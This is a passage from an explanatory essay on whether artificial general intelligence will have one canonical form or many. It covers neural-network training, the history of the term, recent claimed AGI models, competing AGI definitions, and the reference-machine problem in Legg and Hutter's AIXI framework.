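# Whether artificial general intelligence will take one form or many

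## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. A chess engine can only play chess, but a general system could also translate and do most other work that people do by thinking. Definitions differ on whether it must already perform these tasks or need only be able to learn them. Several companies are trying to build AGI, mostly in competition with one another, which raises the question of whether groups working separately will build the same thing.

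Some writers expect general AI to have a canonical form, which every sufficiently general AI would share, whoever built it and however they trained it. Others expect fragmentation, in which general AI exists as many lastingly different systems with no canonical form. The dispute is over whether the differences between systems will gradually disappear as the systems become more capable. Differences between early systems tell us little about this, since early aircraft came in a great variety of shapes and airliners today are hard to tell apart.

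"The same thing" is also ambiguous. Two systems might share a design, represent the world in the same way internally, or only give the same answers. Everyone might also end up using a single system. Systems can be alike in one of these ways but not another. For example, two pocket calculators with quite different circuits give the same answer to every sum. Distinguishing these possibilities in AI requires some vocabulary from machine learning.

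### Two teams and one set of photographs

Suppose two teams receive the same 100,000 photographs of animals, each labeled "dog", "cow", "camel" and so on. Each team wants a program that will label new photographs correctly. Both train a neural network instead of writing rules about ears and tails. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic.

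The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness at each point. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer gives a probability for each label. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the network does. The architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the pattern of connections between units, and ordinary training does not change it.

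At the start the weights are random, so the first guesses are worthless. Say the network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of only 0.2 of being a dog. The training program turns that shortfall into a single number, the loss. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which here comes to about 1.61; had the probability been 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the program moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

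$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is any one weight, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is a small step size that the team picks. The program repeats this update over batch after batch of photographs until the loss is barely falling. The teams choose an architecture, the data, a loss and a procedure, but they don't choose the final weights, which training produces.

Chance also affects training. A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the photographs. If both teams used the same architecture, software, hardware and seed, they would finish with the same weights, or very nearly. If only the seeds differ, the two runs start with different weights, adjust them differently and finish with different weights. Both networks might still label 95 out of 100 new photographs correctly, though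 their five mistakes might differ.

Two networks can have different weights without differing in any interesting way. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about $9 \times 10^{157}$ ways, all of which compute the same thing. Comparing the networks' representations is more informative. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. If a middle layer has 512 units, each photograph produces 512 numbers there, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The fortieth unit in one team's network need not correspond to the fortieth in the other's, but one can still check whether both networks place the husky close to the wolf and far from the camel. If they agree on such distances across thousands of photographs, they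 have organised the animals in much the same way, even if no individual number matches.

More than one method of classification can also fit the same photographs. If every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network could tell the two apart by the shape of the animal or by the colour of the ground, and either method would fit the training data perfectly. The methods would give different answers only for pictures that break the pattern, such as a cow on a beach. A network's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the same data, inclines it towards one method. The architecture is one source of that bias. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture, and so favours solutions that treat a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right. If both teams use convolutional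 networks and end up with similar representations, the similarity may come from the animals or from the bias the networks share, and it takes further experiments to find out which.

Large systems are usually trained in stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, on broad data. A language model, which is a network that works with text, is pre-trained to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or read X-rays. This complicates comparisons between "separately built" systems, because one team may have fine-tuned a copy of another team's weights instead of doing its own pre-training. The two networks would then closely resemble each other, but the resemblance would be evidence of little besides their shared origin.

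### Where the name came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" began as a complaint about the field. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some researchers felt that their colleagues had given up on broadly capable machines in favour of single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Ben Goertzel, one of these researchers, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines risked being thought "a nutcase".

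Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on such machines and could not find a title. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he asked friends for suggestions. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel saw two drawbacks in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's alternative, "strong AI": it implied that everybody else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted their subject with "narrow AI", meaning programs for one specialised area. The book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), appeared at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. In it,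 the editors said they were naming a body of work that had no name.

Somebody later pointed out to Goertzel that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud's definition, the earliest known, covered systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. He added that they might be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, so his definition depended on what the systems could do and left their form open.

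The version of the name that caught on more strongly suggests a single end point. Goertzel thought one of its strengths was that it recalls the "g factor", the single underlying ability that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel's opening chapter to a 2012 collection, described a field that understands intelligence as "a general-purpose capability". A singular noun isn't evidence that all builders are working towards the same result, though it is natural to picture them that way, with some closer than others, if intelligence is one capability. Goertzel himself found fault with all three words, and he objected to "general" on the grounds that every real system will solve some kinds of problem better than others.

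The name also divided researchers. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that it was in effect "a pejorative" for people with more limited aims, some of whose work on games later helped advance the whole field.

### Why one form, and why many

People who expect one form can argue that objects fall, prices respond to shortages and seven is prime whoever builds the system, so accurate systems should end up with much the same model of the world. There may also be one best way to learn from evidence. If so, teams that keep improving their systems are approaching the same ideal, and the differences between their systems reflect how far they still have to go. Different teams might all reach AGI through language. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting the next word is an "AGI-complete" task, because doing it well takes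 so much knowledge of the world that mastering it would make almost every other task possible. A single design, or even a single system, could also spread by copying, even if no law of nature favours it. A trained network is a file of weights, and duplicating the file costs almost nothing compared with training the network. A company with the best system can run as many copies as its computers will hold, and competitors who learn how the system works can imitate it.

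The case for many forms starts with the fact that every real system has limited memory, time and energy. Each has to give something up, and what it gives up depends on its task. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, holds that no single type of intelligence can do everything and that there are trade-offs between abilities. Her example in Scientific American is that young children learn quickly and flexibly, and for the same reason are poor long-term planners. She thinks similar limits apply to machines. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two leading AI researchers, have publicly disputed whether even human intelligence is general. Systems also differ because teams start from different data and make different early decisions, which are hard to undo once thousands of later decisions depend on them. Differences in bodies and tasks may add more variety. A warehouse robot has to balance, grip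 and react within a fraction of a second, while a program that reviews contracts has no body to control, and a system developed for either job may have little use for what the other has learned.

### The setting in late 2026

By early December 2026, several companies offer models that write software, work on advanced mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly survey of the field, *AI #197* (2026), treats OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the newest of the leading models and discusses it alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

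The companies build these models in broadly similar ways. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* notes that the broadest gains so far have come from scaling up pre-trained transformers. A transformer is a neural network architecture that reads a sequence of items, such as fragments of words, and processes each item using information from the others, weighted by relevance. Developers then add software that lets the model plan, use tools and keep notes. This turns it into an agent, a system that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out. Shivam's *AI in 2026* describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta all moving from chatbots towards agents over the year. The leading companies disclose little about their exact architectures or training data, so outsiders can confirm only that the models are similar at this general level. Users do not find the products interchangeable.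 Mowshowitz, for example, judged GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and continued to work mainly with Claude Opus 5.5. That is one person's preference, and it could reflect fine-tuning as easily as a deeper difference between the models.

People disagree about whether any of these models is AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that for him personally "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, several years before Astra. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative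 spark. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

Newer models have not ended the argument. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and reported in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it was only "almost" AGI, even by a definition that leaves out physical work and dealing with people. By "jagged" he means very good at some tasks and oddly weak at others. Given a free choice of topic, Fable found public data and wrote a clever paper estimating that company registrations in Colorado rose about 17 percent when the state cut its filing fee from \$50 to \$1. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing.

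Later in November, Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, prompted Elon Musk to declare that superintelligence was here. Press accounts of the result differ. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported a proof, while Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) reported an improved bound on a related quantity and called the hypothesis unsolved. LeCun replied to Musk that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. His argument does not depend on the mathematics.

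People who argue over whether "it" is AGI are not always talking about the same system, which is part of the difficulty. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around it and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A proposed solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, added to the excitement in September. AGI Society notes that it came from a different and stronger OpenAI model, and that Astra formalised and checked it. More than one system also contributed to Mollick's Colorado paper. Other agents criticised the drafts, and GPT-6 Pro, a model from a rival company, acted as peer reviewer and twice found problems that needed fixing. Some researchers expect general ability to arrive in roughly this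 way, as a "patchwork AGI" of many agents, none of them general alone.

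## What would count as a single general AI

In mathematics, a canonical form is the one member chosen to represent a family of objects that count as equal. For example, 2/4 and 3/6 are different pairs of numbers, but they count as equal under the rule that $a/b$ and $c/d$ are the same whenever $ad = bc$, since $2 \times 6$ and $4 \times 3$ both equal 12. This rule sorts fractions into families, and each family has exactly one member in lowest terms with a positive denominator. For 2/4, 3/6 and 50/100, the canonical form is 1/2.

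Whether two things count as the same depends on which differences we ignore, so we have to settle that rule first. A teacher may treat 2 out of 4 and 50 out of 100 as the same mark. A statistician who wants to know how much the pupil understands will agree with the arithmetic but treat the two results differently, because a hundred questions give far more evidence than four.

The fractions 1/2 and 1/3 remain different in lowest terms, because each family of equal fractions has its own canonical form. So the claim that general AI has one canonical form is that certain differences between systems do not count, and that all sufficiently general systems belong to one family once we ignore those differences. Most of the argument is about whether there is only one family, often between people who have not agreed on which differences to ignore.

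### Kinds of sameness

The strictest kind of sameness is having the same weights in the same architecture, as a file and its copy do. This is too strict to be useful, since it treats the harmless reordering of units as a real difference. To see why the reordering is harmless, suppose a network takes in two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has one hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, with three units. Unit P computes $\max(0,a)$, unit Q computes $\max(0,b)$ and unit R computes $\max(0,a-b)$. The output multiplies these by 4, −3 and 5 and adds them up:

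$$y = 4\max(0,a) - 3\max(0,b) + 5\max(0,a-b)$$

With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the output is $12 - 3 + 10 = 19$. If we list the units in the order Q, P, R and move each unit's connections with it, the weights change. The first unit now takes $b$ as input instead of $a$, and the output multiplies that unit's value by −3 instead of 4. The total is $-3 + 12 + 10$, which is still 19. The two networks give the same output for every other input too, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. Three units can be arranged in $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ orders, so six settings of the weights compute the same function.

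*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. The count of six assumes that the three units differ. *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth* (2018) points out that units with identical weights can trade places without changing even the list. Six is also only a minimum. Doubling the weight into P and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged too, because $2\max(0,2a)=4\max(0,a)$.

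Listing the units by outgoing weight, smallest first, gives the six orders a canonical form, since every version becomes Q, P, R. Ignoring the order is safe even if training continues. According to *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026), reordering changes neither the function nor the local shape of the loss, so the six networks would still compute the same function as each other after further training on the same data.

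Two systems have the same input-output behaviour if they respond alike to every possible input, whatever their weights. Nobody can check every input to a large model, so in practice a claim that two models behave the same rests on a sample. Two networks that respond alike to 10,000 photographs may still respond differently to another, such as one of a cow on a beach.

Two systems can also share an internal method, but matching outputs don't prove that they do. One program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both print 5,050, and their methods would agree for any other whole number in place of 100. Similar representations are evidence of a shared method but not proof, because two networks could encode photographs in similar ways and then use the encodings differently.

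Having the same range of abilities is a looser standard for counting systems as a single AI. Two doctors may be equally good at diagnosis, surgery and talking to patients, and still disagree about a particular case. Sharing a learning principle is the loosest standard, since two children may learn language by the same process and end up with one speaking Finnish and the other Quechua.

This order of strictness is only rough. Systems with identical weights behave identically, and systems that behave identically have the same range of abilities, at least if speed and cost don't matter. Internal method doesn't fit neatly into this order, because the two adding programs behave alike but use different methods, while two people using the same method for long division can get different answers if one makes a mistake. A shared learning principle doesn't guarantee the same weights, behaviour, abilities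 or method.

The serious disagreement is over whether general AIs will share internal methods, ranges of ability and detailed learning principles. There is little dispute about weights, because separate teams will almost certainly never arrive at the same ones. There is also little dispute about very broad learning principles. If "adjust the weights to lower a loss" counts as one, most of today's leading systems already share it, but so does the animal classifier from the last section, so we can learn almost nothing about general AI from it.

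### How many systems are there?

All of these are ways of comparing two systems. How many systems are in operation is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one counts.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, September 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. These agents may have run on more than one model, but suppose for simplicity that they all ran on the same weights. Then there was one model, and the agents also had the same input-output behaviour, provided we treat each agent's instructions and notes as part of its input and allow for randomness in its choice of words. But they were doing different jobs, and one could damage a file while the others left it alone, so anyone supervising them has to count agents. Anthropic said that it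 screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

Someone who wants a second opinion should count AIs by how independent their errors are. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, point out that a model criticising its own work has the same gaps it had when producing it. If its training data lacked some chemical interaction, it will generally miss that interaction as a critic too. They describe three ways in which agents can vary. Copies of one model can choose their words with more or less randomness, which sometimes gets one copy out of a dead end where another is stuck. Copies can also work from different instructions, so that one reasons as an economist and another as a political theorist. Finally, the underlying models can differ in training data or architecture, and Singer and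 Garzino Demo expect largely independent errors only in this case. They argue from formal results and the history of human research groups, not from measurements of AI teams, so how independent the errors would be remains open. Still, agreement among 30,000 copies is clearly much weaker evidence than agreement among 30,000 separate investigators.

Two runs of one training recipe with different seeds normally produce weights that cannot be matched by reordering units, and the resulting models behave a little differently. They share a learning principle and probably a range of abilities, but experiments are needed to determine whether they use the same internal method. If they do, that only weakly supports a canonical form, because the shared data and architecture may explain the similarity. It would be a more serious problem for the idea of a canonical form if highly capable runs settled on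 different methods, since even a shared recipe would not have produced one form.

Fine-tuned models can also be alike in some ways and different in others. Suppose a hospital and a software company each fine-tune a copy of the same pre-trained base model, the hospital on X-rays and the software company on code. The two models may behave less alike than the two seeds did, and one may have abilities that the other lacks. Yet both probably use much of the method they inherited, including any faults in it. A customer could reasonably call them two products, but a researcher looking for convergence should count the base model only once, however many fine-tuned versions it has.

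In a mixture-of-experts model, a part of the network called the router sends each piece of input to a few blocks of weights, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that, despite the name, the experts are not a committee, because they learn together under a single loss and share other parts of the network, so they also tend to share blind spots. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI should specialise, cites the same architecture as an example of internal specialisation. The two descriptions are compatible, because a single model need not use one method throughout. An expert also cannot work alone, because its input is the internal activity of the surrounding network, not a question someone could type in.

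A router can also direct questions to separate models, such as one trained for law, another for medicine and a third for code. To the user, this can look exactly like a mixture-of-experts model, because they type a question into one box and get one answer. However, each specialist can be taken out and used alone, and may come from a different company. There is one system if we count services, but four if we count models and the router is also a model. If each specialist is narrow but together they cover what a person can do, the result is a simple patchwork AGI. The boundary between this and a mixture-of-experts model is blurry, because engineers could join the specialists' networks and train the whole under one loss.

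### What the definitions of AGI leave open

Whether any of these arrangements is a *general* AI depends on the definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system can learn to do tasks or can already do them. The second is the scope of the tasks: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do. They reject most existing definitions, but one can use their axes without agreeing.

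Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula scores an agent across every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet, who created the first of the ARC-AGI tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what was built into it and how much experience it has had. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, combines how well a system performs (depth) with how many kinds of task it can perform (breadth). OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

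The most detailed of the five is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of the abilities this involves comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each of ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, counts for 10 percent of the score, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, then new, scored 57 percent.

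| Definition | Learning or doing | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Doing, though an agent in a strange environment must also learn | Anything computable |
| Chollet | Learning | Tasks within human experience |
| Morris and colleagues | Doing | A wide range of non-physical human tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Doing, with learning among the abilities tested | Core mental abilities of a well-educated adult |
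| OpenAI Charter | Doing | Most human work of economic value |

The number of AGIs we count can depend on whether general intelligence means the ability to learn or the ability to perform tasks. Suppose a warehouse robot and a contract-review system run the same learning program, but after a year of experience they have no skills in common. They may both be examples of one AGI under the first definition, but under the second they are two specialists and neither qualifies. Two people could therefore expect this same outcome and still disagree about whether general AI will take one form or many.

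Many different systems could meet any one of the five definitions. Different learners may acquire skills with equal efficiency, and different agents may achieve the same number of goals, except perhaps at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by capabilities rather than processes. The Charter's definition is looser still, because it requires only "most" valuable work. Two systems that each outperformed people at 60 percent of that work, measured by value, might overlap on only 20 percent. The Charter also uses the plural "systems", which could cover a group of specialists that reach the threshold only together.

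As systems approach AGI as measured by the ten-ability score, their ability profiles must converge. Two systems at 50 percent could have no points in common, if one had full marks in five abilities and the other had full marks in the remaining five. Two systems at 57 percent must share at least 14 points ($57 + 57 - 100$), two at 90 percent must share at least 80, and two at 100 percent have identical profiles. Because this convergence follows from arithmetic alone, a chart showing profiles becoming more similar as scores rise would be poor evidence that intelligence has one natural form.

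Systems that pass could still use quite different methods, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities, so that a system cannot pass by working around a weakness. For example, a system that cannot store new memories should not pass by rereading long notes. (Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.) How strictly examiners apply this will affect how much the passing systems differ.

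The result also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes general intelligence as sufficiency across many domains rather than a single competence, and compares several ways of averaging the scores. Adding them lets strength in mathematics make up for a lack of memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a zero because at least one of its scores is zero. Neither rule requires the abilities to come from one network, so a router that sends tasks to separate specialist models could pass, provided the specialists could also handle tasks that combine abilities, such as matching a voice to a face.

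### The pluralist criticism

Whether to add or multiply the scores depends on a judgement about how much a missing ability matters, and some critics think every definition of AGI depends on such judgements. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes and praises it. The paper argues that people disagree about AGI because they disagree about what is worth valuing, so better measurement will not settle the disagreement.

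They find such choices throughout the field. Defining AGI by economically valuable work treats other work as less important. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explaining why, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Most tests examine one model working alone, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that firms and academic communities can also be more or less intelligent. Someone who accepts his view may count a thousand narrow systems working together as a single general intelligence, while a benchmark designer would count each system separately.

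Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that a shared standard changes what people build. They cite critics who say the levels of driving automation, an engineering scale for self-driving cars, promoted a uniform vision of the future of transport. A standard for AGI could do the same. People might then take its success as evidence that all intelligence takes one form, when developers had been aiming at one list of tasks.

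One can accept most of this and still think that the question of one form or many has a factual answer. Health is also a thick concept, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say. People disagree about whether it means a long life, freedom from pain or being able to work, but doctors can still find out whether smoking shortens lives. Values may determine which abilities we care about, but once those abilities are named, whether the systems that have them use similar methods is a factual question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction about definitions based on human mental tests. The theory of human abilities came from elsewhere, but the people who turned it into a test for AI chose how to adapt and weight the tasks and where to set the pass mark, and they should disclose those choices.

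Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough, because most people lack the expertise to identify the alternatives, and they want the people AI will affect to have a say in setting the goals. This is a serious argument about who should choose the standard, but it does not show that systems judged by a given standard will differ. They also concede that tying an account of intelligence to its social context might make systems in different contexts harder to compare, and without some comparison nobody could tell whether general AI had one form or many.

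Their warning about standards is harder to answer, and it affects how to interpret the evidence. If two companies train for the same benchmark and their models become alike on it, the benchmark alone may explain the similarity. Similarity on tasks neither company targeted, or between systems built for different purposes, would be more informative.

### Single and canonical

Even if only one kind of general AI existed, it might not be canonical. Singer and Garzino Demo observe that people in the field already talk about "the" AGI, as if one model were bound to be it. They trace this partly to leaderboards, which rank individual models and bring money and prestige to whoever comes top, and partly to the reliable gains from making a single model bigger. Goldfeder and colleagues note that language models that produce text one piece at a time dominate general-purpose AI, and that shared tools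 and benchmarks help keep them dominant. They think this design may be only a local optimum, better than small variations on itself but worse than something quite different that few people are trying.

If an early lead attracts tools and followers, one design could become dominant because it was ahead when everyone else had to choose. The best design would attract them too, so dominance alone doesn't show whether a design won by luck or merit. General AI has a canonical form only if teams that began with different tools, tests and early successes would still have arrived at the same design. We can't tell that from the number of designs in use today, because we have only one history to observe.

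Conversely, every company and government might independently arrive at the same design and run it in millions of copies, with different owners, memories and instructions. The copies would not have to cooperate or even have the same goals. When a chess program plays itself, for example, both sides have the same design but opposite goals.

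## Whether theory defines one ideal general intelligence

We can't tell from today's designs whether all builders are heading towards one ideal system, but we might be able to tell from mathematics. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is the best-developed attempt to describe such an ideal, because it comes with a formula and an agent that gets the highest possible score.

### A score for every possible agent

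In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent will learn this after enough rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, problem or job fits this framework, because the environment can give rewards for whatever we want done.

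An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so this value lies between 0 and 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

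There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Giving more weight to simple ones follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, people say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $k$ is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. Both answers fit the first four numbers, and we choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

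A specialist scores badly because the sum covers so many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did extremely well in one fairly complex environment and could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation.

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI starts by treating the weights as probabilities, so simpler environments are more likely to be the real one. After each observation, it raises the probability of environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the probability of the rest. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments.

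AIXI's place at the top of Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale is weaker evidence for a canonical form of intelligence than it seems, because they derived the scale from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI looks canonical because its definition mentions no language, culture, body or training set, and because the scale places every real system below it, which makes the differences between today's systems look like different ways of falling short.

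Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. A system can at most approach AIXI's score, and it could do that without working the way AIXI does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, imagine an agent with a table of what AIXI would do in every possible situation up to a fixed number of steps, after which the agent repeats a single action for ever. Their version of the measure gives less and less weight to later rewards, so a long enough table brings the agent's score arbitrarily close to AIXI's. The table would be absurdly large, but the agent would do no learning or reasoning. So AIXI could at best be a canonical form for behaviour, not for internal method. Even its behaviour isn't quite unique, since AIXI may take either of two actions that have the same expected reward.

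### The reference machine

The main difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To define $K$, we have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This amounts to choosing a programming language, and an environment with a short description in one language may have a long one in another.

The usual reply is that the choice of reference machine changes complexity only "up to a constant", because any reference machine can simulate any other using a translation program. If that program is 200 bits long, switching machines adds at most 200 bits to the complexity of anything, whether a row of zeros or an encyclopaedia.

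This reply works well for a system that only predicts. If a system predicts the next bit of a sequence by weighing every possible program that might be generating it, changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence is. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that we can make every sequence long by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. Two ideal predictors with different machines would therefore agree once they had seen enough of the same data.

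Agents are different. In one example, Leike and Hutter take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", and construct a reference machine on which a particular environment has a very short program. In this environment, everything goes on as normal while the agent follows the rule, but once the agent breaks it, all rewards stop permanently. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior (the set of probabilities a system holds before it sees any evidence) a dogmatic prior.

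Suppose AIXI starts out 99 percent sure that it is in the punishing environment and assigns the other 1 percent to the normal mixture of possibilities. Breaking the rule then has an expected value of at most 0.01, because the reward is zero in the punishing environment and cannot exceed 1 anywhere else. AIXI will follow the rule as long as doing so is worth more than 0.01. Experience will never change this, because an agent that never breaks the rule makes the same observations whether or not it is in the punishing environment.

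Since the rule can be anything, we can fix one machine for measuring intelligence and choose another for building AIXI so that AIXI scores as close as we like to the lowest possible score, which is worse than acting at random. If we instead choose the measuring machine to suit a particular agent, any computable agent can score as close as we like to the maximum, including one that does nothing. If the agent's lifetime is finite, we can make AIXI behave in any possible way by choosing the machine it is built on. "AIXI" therefore refers to a family that includes almost every agent. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory".

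The constant between such perverse machines and normal ones can be small. By Leike and Hutter's bound, the dogmatic machine in the example needs only 7 extra bits to run any program for the normal machine. Imitating the dogmatic machine on the normal one takes roughly as many bits as describing the normal machine, the rule and the number 0.01, which isn't many for a rule like "do nothing".

More fundamentally, the constant doesn't help because an agent's actions affect what it learns. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it recovers from early mistakes, but an agent sees only what follows from the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had behaved differently. A small difference between two priors can therefore lead to a permanent difference in behaviour.

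Defenders of a unique ideal can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if we use only simple machines. They may be right, but their claim requires a definition of a simple or natural machine. We could call a machine natural if it is easy to imitate on a standard one, but then we have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this choice by rating all the machines against one another, according to how easily each can imitate the others. He looked for a stable set of ratings, but none exists.

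Another repair is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly picks one of the environments it considers possible, in proportion to their probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which also explores, does almost as well as possible in the long run in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But Leike and Hutter note that it has to try actions that, by its own calculations, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where rewards are low and no action can raise them. Two ideal explorers could still differ in how much danger they accept in order to learn.

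Not everyone accepts the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) argues that the mistake is to treat intelligence as a property of software alone, regardless of what runs it.

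### No Free Lunch

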